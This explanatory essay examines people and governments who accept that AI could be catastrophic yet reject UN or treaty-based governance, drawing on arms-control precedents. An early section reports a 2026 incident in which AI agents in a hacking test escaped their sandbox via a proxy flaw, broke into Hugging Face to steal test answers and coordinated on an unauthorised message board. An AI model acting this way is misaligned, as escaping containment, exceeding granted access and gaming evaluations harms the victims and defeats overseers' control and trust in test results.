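# Accepting catastrophic AI risk while distrusting global institutions to manage it

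## Who thinks AI could be catastrophic and still rejects global governance?

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe do not want the United Nations, or a treaty open to every country, to manage the danger. They would rather leave it to a single government, an alliance of democracies, or a few great powers that keep one another in check. They argue that in global institutions members block each other, authoritarian governments gain influence over the agenda, rules are weakened until the least willing member will sign, and officials do not understand the technology. Most of these complaints are familiar from arms control and climate policy.

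People hold this view if they meet two conditions. They see a realistic possibility that AI could cause harm on the scale of mass death or leave humans permanently without control of their future. They also refuse to give authority over AI to a universal treaty or to a global body, meaning an institution open to all states and usually tied to the UN. Many people who oppose UN rules on AI meet only the second condition. They think the danger is imaginary, so their opposition is not evidence about how well the UN would handle a real one.

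### The risks in question

A handful of companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and most of the feared harms start with those models. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. In a biological or cyber attack, a terrorist group or hostile state uses a model, for example, to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. A government, a company or a few individuals with far better AI than anyone else could also use it to seize power and rule without consent, with little prospect of being removed.

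Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest more on judgement than measurement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, collects several. In a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25%.

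The most concrete case so far dates from July 2026. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment had no direct internet connection, only a proxy server for installing software packages. The models exploited a flaw in the proxy that its vendor did not know about, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to get into its production database and take the solutions.

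The scale of the attack became public a month later. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

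The attack injured no one and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about the same behaviour from more capable AI. He thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more guarded. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

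Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. Some of the facts support them. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. But nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, and lax containment explains how they got out better than it explains what they did next. The incident is decent evidence that the ingredients of a loss of control exist, though someone could accept all of these facts and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

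### What they refuse

The UN has two AI bodies, and neither can make binding rules. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue to draw on its work. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, after months of negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The panel of 40 independent experts released a preliminary report in July 2026 and its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident, that September. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year to discuss safety, the compatibility of national rules and the needs of developing countries, but not military uses. Since the two bodies only produce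 reports and hold meetings, the dispute is mainly over what they might become.

One proposal for global governance is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like it, with authority to inspect and audit. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favorably of the idea the following month, but nobody has built such an agency.

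The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far more demanding. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until it is safe to do so, which may take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and supply the first members of its Executive Council. Other states would join over time, some under threat of sanctions.

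The central limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or four times the limit.

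To enforce it, the coalition would locate the world's existing AI chips, track new ones as factories made them, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. If a state or company went ahead anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

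Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They make an exception because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years and would fall below the monitoring threshold.

They concede that the agreement would give up America's technological lead, might leak secrets through inspections, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present race does. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. They argue that it should cover every country because anything narrower would fail quickly. A pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a deal between the United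 States and China without global enforcement would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up.

Under the draft, two powers would make the decisions rather than the UN's 193 members, so a sceptic whose only complaint was that large assemblies cannot decide anything might tolerate it. That sceptic would still have to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres and believe that the checks on China worked.

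### Who holds the view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest example. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, he argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that nobody yet knows how to control it reliably, and that it would also be disastrous if only an authoritarian state had it. He thought an international safety treaty was unrealistic, since any government that took the danger seriously would also see how much military power was at stake. He proposed a project directed by the US government instead.

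Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They take loss of control and engineered pathogens seriously, but would rely on deterrence between states for protection. Each government would know that rivals will sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their rejection of global governance is milder than Aschenbrenner's. They borrow freely from nuclear arms control, and they are unwilling to rely on global institutions but not especially hostile to them.

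Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, is the most hostile to global governance of this group. In interviews and lectures during 2025, he granted that technology, including AI, could end in catastrophe, but said he was even more afraid of the world government that frightened people might accept to prevent one. He has also said he worries about technological stagnation, so his distrust of global governance is clearer than his view of how large the AI risk is.

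Amodei partly fits this description. His September 2026 essay proposes three steps for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments only in the third step, "to the extent this is possible", and with attention to how hard compliance is to check.

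Amodei adds that the steps need not come in strict order and that some may prove much harder than others. He has favoured an "entente" of democracies since 2024, and pacing appeals to him partly because the United States could keep its lead. Yet he briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, which suggests that he has not given up on global institutions and that his distrust is mostly about the order in which to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who briefed the same session, is a little further from rejecting global governance. After Amodei's essay, he said his industry needs the US government to help with international coordination, as reported in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

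### The US administration

The United States government rejects global governance more often than anyone else on that list, and from a more powerful position, so it clearly distrusts global institutions. It is much harder to tell whether its officials accept that AI could be catastrophic, because they have said different things at different times and to different audiences.

The US refusal is fairly new. CSIS recounts that in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Under Joe Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. But in February 2025, the second Trump administration declined to sign the nonbinding declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned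 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry.

Three months later, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the United States could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said that he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He did not dispute that AI could be dangerous, but he objected to a pause. The outcome he described, subjection to a foreign power with better AI, is a version of the seizure of power that worries Aschenbrenner.

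Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Axios inferred that after an AI disaster, the United States might stay out of any agreement other countries made in response. CSIS traced the policy to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained of burdensome regulation, cultural agendas at odds with American values, and growing Chinese Communist Party influence in international bodies. The administration would rather set global standards by exporting American technology.

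Two of those three complaints have nothing to do with catastrophe. In the same UN debate, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and put it alongside social equity and climate "catastrophism". In New Delhi the following February, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for keeping up a "general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he said had gone unused for decades because of fear. According to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), he also said that talk of safety raised the danger of "tyrannical control", so he does fear a seizure of power, but by regulators.

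Trump himself made several statements about AI in September 2026, after Amodei's essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that on the 13th, at his golf resort in Ireland, he allowed that guardrails were possible but said critics were raising "things that won't happen". He added that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart, "High IQ" president. In the same series of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which seems to imply that its products could do harm.

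On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He acknowledged that every major technology brings challenges. He also announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence" from then on because, he said, it "sounds much better" (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

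Three days later, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as isolated in wanting faster AI development without government ground rules, and contrasted Trump even with China's leader, Xi Jinping. That is a fair account of what leaders said, but the gap in commitments was narrower. Before the Assembly, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, noted that neither the United States nor China had joined them.

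By November Trump's tone had changed. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported his answer when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. He said that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was open to working with Democrats on guardrails. He wrongly claimed that China had no such restrictions; its internet regulator has required public generative AI services to register since 2023.

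Kratsios's own statements don't show that he thinks AI could be catastrophic, and neither did Trump's in September. In November, Trump acknowledged that AI poses risks but called them manageable, which falls well short of calling them catastrophic. Vance comes closest to accepting catastrophic risk, but the evidence is a single interview answer, which he hedged.

The administration's documents are harder to classify than its speeches. The AI Action Plan criticizes international bodies, but it also warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and nuclear weapons, and it directs federal agencies to test for this. Official policy comes close to accepting that terrorists and hostile states could use AI to cause a catastrophe, but it mostly sets aside the risk of losing control of AI. These positions are consistent, and they would explain why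 the same officials prepare for AI-assisted bioweapons and mock the idea of robots in the streets.

Trump cited the rivalry with China both when he dismissed the danger of AI and when he conceded some of it, and Vance based his whole answer on it. These officials' stated reason for refusing a global body would still apply if they came to believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

### People who doubt the risk

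The remaining, larger group opposes global governance because it sees little danger to manage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, has called the dangers overblown. ABC News reported that Trump telephoned Huang during a podcast recording on the day of the "hoax" post, and that the two agreed there was too much alarmism. Nvidia sells the chips on which frontier AI runs, so Huang has an obvious interest in this view, though he could still be right.

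Trump defended his doubts about AI warnings by telling the General Assembly that the people who now say AI will kill everyone are the people who said global warming would do so within 12 years. Borenstein found that the 2018 UN report behind the claim warned that the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5°C of warming and did not say that everyone would die. Even if the claim were accurate, it would show only that some forecasters had been wrong about a different subject.

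The doubters' position depends more on events than Aschenbrenner's or Thiel's does. A second incident like the one at Hugging Face, but with real damage, would undercut Huang's reason for opposing a global body. It would not change Aschenbrenner's position, because he already expects worse and distrusts treaties for other reasons.

Some of the panel's sharpest critics belong in neither camp. Tucker and colleagues regard loss of control as an abstraction that distracts from ordinary corporate liability, and they complain that the panel is opaque. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) faults the panel's preliminary report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. Both object that the UN is too lenient with companies, nearly the opposite of what Kratsios told the Security Council.

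## Are global institutions too gridlocked to act in time?

An institution is gridlocked when its members block one another and so decide nothing. How much this matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. Amodei and others in the industry expect decisive advances in AI within one to two years, and hardly any arms-control treaty with inspections has taken so little time. Some researchers expect the advances to take far longer, in which case a treaty that takes ten years could still come in time.

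### How one state can stop the rest

Conferences that write arms-control treaties usually decide by consensus instead of voting. The chair asks whether any delegation objects to a text, and a single objection stops it.

The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member. A resolution needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it, except on procedural matters. The United States and China, whose companies lead in frontier AI, could therefore each block a binding rule on AI. The General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, has no veto and can pass a resolution by majority, but its resolutions on AI would only be recommendations.

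Ratification adds a further delay. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, usually after a vote in the national legislature, and it normally comes into force once a set number of them have done so. The nuclear test ban treaty shows how long this can take. In August 1996 India blocked the finished text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia got around the consensus rule by taking the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a month later by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states with nuclear technology have all ratified it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and thirty years after the Assembly's vote the treaty is still not in force.

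### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a human decision, are the longest-running attempt to write international law on AI. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose five protocols restrict particular arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met in May 2014, three years before researchers published the neural-network design behind today's frontier models.

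The parties set up a formal expert group in December 2016, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) traces its mandate from one meeting to the next. The group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019, and in 2023 the parties asked it to draft the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners, delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates for the following year.

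The decisive meeting was the November 2026 review conference, where seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 parties, so the proposal would probably have passed under majority voting.

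Magnus Løvold, who followed the wording through the week, works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia held up the agenda on Monday. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its key parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use for wording they have not agreed on. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.

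Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step through the night. At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

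Løvold is a partisan, but the Associated Press described the same result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). It reported that the parties would "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. If the parties keep to the new date, they will have an agreed text 14 years after the experts first met, and would still need to ratify it.

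Delegates failed on the last night in Geneva because Russia did not want binding rules, the United States was not keen on them either, and the consensus rule made those objections decisive. Slowness doesn't explain this well, although Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told the Associated Press that "diplomats are very slow", and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, similarly traced the UN's difficulty with AI to procedures "designed in an era of telegrams". The delegates rewrote the central sentence at least four times in about twelve hours, and better drafting procedures would have changed little.

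States frustrated with a gridlocked institution can negotiate outside it. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on anti-personnel landmines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, which they signed 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. The ban still achieved a good deal, because most of the countries where mines were killing civilians did join. But an agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would miss nearly all the companies it was meant to govern.

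### Inspecting laboratories and investigating attacks

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but gives nobody the job of checking that states comply. Governments began studying how to fix this in 1991 and opened formal negotiations on a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair had a complete draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another state accused them of cheating.

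In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the negotiations. Its negotiators said the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The other governments did not continue without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The parties suspended their review conference for a year, and the convention still has no inspectors.

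The American objections were reasonable, since a small laboratory that makes vaccines can also make a weapon, and a visitor may not be able to tell which it has been doing. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), Jordan Ryan grants that the collapse showed how hard it is to design inspections that work and that governments will accept, but he takes this as a reason to start designing them for AI early. That is sensible advice, but it offers little comfort to anyone who thinks there are only two years left to act, because work on the protocol had already taken ten years when the United States withdrew.

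Russia used its veto to end an investigation into chemical attacks in the Syrian war. The UN Security Council had voted unanimously in 2015 to set up the inquiry jointly with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical arms, to establish who was carrying out the attacks. After a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, Russia, Syria's ally, also vetoed a resolution condemning the attack and demanding that the Syrian government cooperate with investigators.

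On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the inquiry's mandate. Two days later the inquiry reported that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, the second a Japanese proposal for just 30 days, and the inquiry closed.

The OPCW's members can decide by a two-thirds vote. In June 2018, seven months after the inquiry closed, they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation itself name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Its new team published its first findings in April 2020 and blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. So a body without a veto did overcome the blockage, but it took more than two years.

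Permanent members could still use their vetoes after an AI disaster. If AI agents from an American company did serious damage abroad, the United States could stop the Security Council from ordering an investigation, and China could do the same for a Chinese company.

### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. On 23 September 2026, France convened the first session specifically on the safety of frontier AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The center also notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate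 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. On the day of the Council session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face head Clément Delangue briefed the Council. Altman told it, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of what they asked for.

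Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying other states of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Delangue, whose company was the victim in July, wanted companies to share the full logs of what their agents had done.

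These requests are much weaker than the MIRI draft treaty, which would cap training runs and put inspectors in data centres. Only Amodei's request for verification comes close, and he didn't say how it would work.

Kratsios replied for the United States that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". He said talks at the UN must not "drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

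Fu Cong, China's ambassador, supported shared global governance but spent part of his speech on American policy. He warned countries against forming an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and against unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He also urged them to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of their own models this way. Russia's deputy ambassador said that states should decide at national level how to keep humans in control of AI, and that any dialogue between them must rest on consensus (Shang and Tan, 2026, *Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks*). Two months later, Russia used a consensus rule to its advantage in Geneva.

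The session was a briefing, at which members do not vote, so nobody had to use a veto. It is still fair to conclude that a binding resolution would have failed, because the American position alone would have been enough to block it.

Governments that wanted more had already acted outside the Council. Two days before the session, a mostly European declaration on human control of AI called for binding safety measures. Finland and Norway led it and 22 governments backed it, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *Statement*. They could sign quickly because they needed nobody else's consent, and the United States and China could stay out without stopping it.

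Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on AI, welcomed the declaration but wants every country to start licensing AI companies now and to bar any that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country can do that without a treaty. Licensing gives governments with large markets some influence over American and Chinese companies, though probably not enough to stop a company from training a dangerous model at home.

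Washington and Beijing did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents the same week, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

### Agreements that came quickly

In May 1985, three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In September 1987, 28 months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed rich countries to halving their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants causing the damage, by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0, and it came into force in January 1989.

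The protocol also has an unusual rule that lets a large majority of the parties, if they cannot reach consensus, vote to tighten the cuts on substances the treaty already covers. The change binds every party without another round of ratification. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn the halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out.

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol about two years after a British paper reported the ozone hole. Amodei thinks about that much time is left, so the protocol is the best precedent that defenders of global governance have. It is a little less impressive when counted from an earlier date. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, governments began negotiating in 1982, and they signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. The discovery sped up a process that was already well under way.

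Conditions also favored an agreement on ozone. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when substitutes were in sight. Frontier AI also comes from a handful of companies, and some of their chief executives are now asking for common rules. But no government expected CFCs to help it win a war. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" is the reason to doubt that the ozone precedent applies to AI.

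The Chernobyl disaster led to a closer match for what Altman, Amodei and Bengio requested. The Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 26 September, a convention opened for signature that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect a month later because only three states had to consent first. Although the Cold War was still going on, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed on the first day.

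The Security Council can act even faster. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The order was binding immediately, without ratification, and came two months after the United States had rejected the biological weapons protocol.

The UN's scientific panel on AI was quick too. The General Assembly approved it 11 months after an advisory body recommended it, and the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The panel can only advise, so governments had little reason to oppose it, and its speed is weak evidence of how fast the UN could agree on an enforceable rule.

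How quickly states reached agreement depended mostly on what the agreement demanded of them. They agreed within months to report accidents and to pursue terrorists whom none of the permanent members of the Security Council wanted to protect. They stalled over inspections of their own laboratories and limits on weapons they hoped to use. On that pattern, a convention on reporting AI incidents could be in place within two years, possibly much sooner after a serious accident. A cap on training runs enforced by foreign inspectors would probably take longer than the time Amodei thinks is left.

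### Who causes the gridlock

Defenders of global governance can reply that governments that complain of gridlock often cause it. The United States ended the talks on biological inspections, declined to ratify the test ban, helped weaken the text in Geneva, and told the Security Council in September that it wanted no new global structure for AI. The gridlock that American officials criticize is therefore partly the result of American policy.

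This is a strong answer to the administration, because a government cannot justify its refusal by treating that refusal as an outside constraint. If Washington wanted a convention on AI incidents, for example, the most likely obstacle to one would be gone.

This argument is much weaker against Aschenbrenner, because he has no vote at the UN. If the military stakes rule out a treaty, as he argues, it doesn't matter which government objects first. If anything, he predicted American obstruction.

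Washington is not the only obstacle. Russia cast the Syrian vetoes and raised the objections that took "negotiate" out of the Geneva text in the early hours of 21 November. A more willing American government could have argued against those objections, but it could not have outvoted Russia under the CCW's rules.

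## Could authoritarian states capture a global AI body?

If the talks on autonomous weapons had used majority voting, Russia could not have held them up. But under majority voting, authoritarian governments may have the majority. Capture happens when a member or interest group steers an institution towards its own ends. People who fear this in AI mostly worry about China, and to a lesser extent Russia.

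### How governments do it

The simplest way for an authoritarian state to capture a global body is to assemble a bloc of votes. In August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Western governments asked the Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, to debate the report. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. China had no veto there, but enough governments voted with it, including several that had borrowed heavily from Chinese state banks.

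Senior posts matter because the head of an agency hires its staff and shapes what its members discuss. Around 2020, Chinese nationals ran four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies. One was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets rules for air travel. It invited Taiwan to its assembly in 2013 but not in 2016, when it had a Chinese secretary-general and Taiwan had a new president whom Beijing disliked. Other governments can contest these jobs. In 2020 the United States campaigned against China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization, and a Singaporean won by 55 votes to 28. Two years later an American beat a Russian by 139 votes to 25 for the top job at the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency.

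Influence through funding is harder to judge. China pays about 20% of the UN's regular budget and the United States 22%, and any government can also give money to programmes it likes. In August 2026 China's legislature agreed to fund some of the development work of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which links national parliaments, according to IPU (2026). Such funding isn't improper, and rich democracies provide it too, but an agency that relies on a donor will hesitate to offend it.

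A government can also get its way by setting the agenda, because whoever submits the first draft largely decides what everyone else debates. Or it can work through technical standards bodies, where company engineers do most of the drafting and many governments send nobody to review it.

### The American complaint

The US government made the charge officially in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the administration names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the ITU, and ICANN, which manages the internet's addresses. It says too many of their AI efforts call for burdensome regulation, promote un-American cultural agendas through vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape the standards for surveillance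 and facial recognition.

The complaint covers less than its heading suggests. The only Chinese influence it describes comes from companies and concerns one family of products. China isn't a member of the OECD or the G7. Tech Policy Press commented that the administration seemed more annoyed by regulation than by China, which is a fair reading.

The administration's July 2025 plan told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in international bodies to argue for innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed that aim but criticized the plan for treating allies as customers or obstacles. Two months later, Kratsios went well beyond the plan and totally rejected global governance.

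Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make a stronger case in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, pointing out that Chinese regulators have treated AI safety mainly as the safety of the regime. A think tank under China's industry ministry publishes a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models, with a category for "sensitive politics" that includes territorial claims and historical questions. If a global body borrowed such a test, a model could fail it for giving frank answers about Taiwan. This kind of capture would be easy to miss because the body would still use the word "safety" but mean something different by it.

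Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may be more for show than substantive. They still want the United States to take part because, they argue, China gains influence whenever the United States withdraws.

### Russia's cybercrime treaty

The UN convention on cybercrime is the best test of these fears, because Russia started it. Russia had long opposed the Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, which the United States and many other countries outside Europe have joined. In 2017 Russia sent the UN a draft of its own. In 2019 Russia, China, North Korea, Syria, Belarus and others proposed a resolution to begin negotiating a global treaty.

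The General Assembly passed the resolution that December by 79 votes to 60, over strong American and European opposition, according to the Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime*. The other 54 members abstained or did not vote, so about two fifths of the UN's membership was enough to start a negotiation that most democracies did not want.

Russia did less well after that. In 2021 Brazil persuaded the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority whenever the negotiating committee could not reach consensus. Russia's draft from the same year would have created offences of extremism and of incitement to "subversive" activity. The final text left out both and covers hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and similar crimes.

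The negotiators fought hardest over human rights. Cuba, Iran and Russia complained that the draft mentioned human rights too often, while Canada, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States wanted more explicit protection, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*. Most of the dispute concerned two articles. Article 6.2 bars anyone from reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights, and Article 24 requires safeguards on the surveillance powers that states create under the treaty. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran called for votes to remove such protections and lost every one, according to Walker and Oliveira's *The final call* (2024).

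The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged states not to ratify it, arguing that it obliges governments to set up broad powers of electronic surveillance and to help one another investigate a wide range of crimes, including some that involve no computer, without adequate safeguards. States must be ready to share electronic evidence on any offence with a maximum sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes insulting the ruler. A state may refuse a request that it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but two repressive governments that help each other will not want to refuse.

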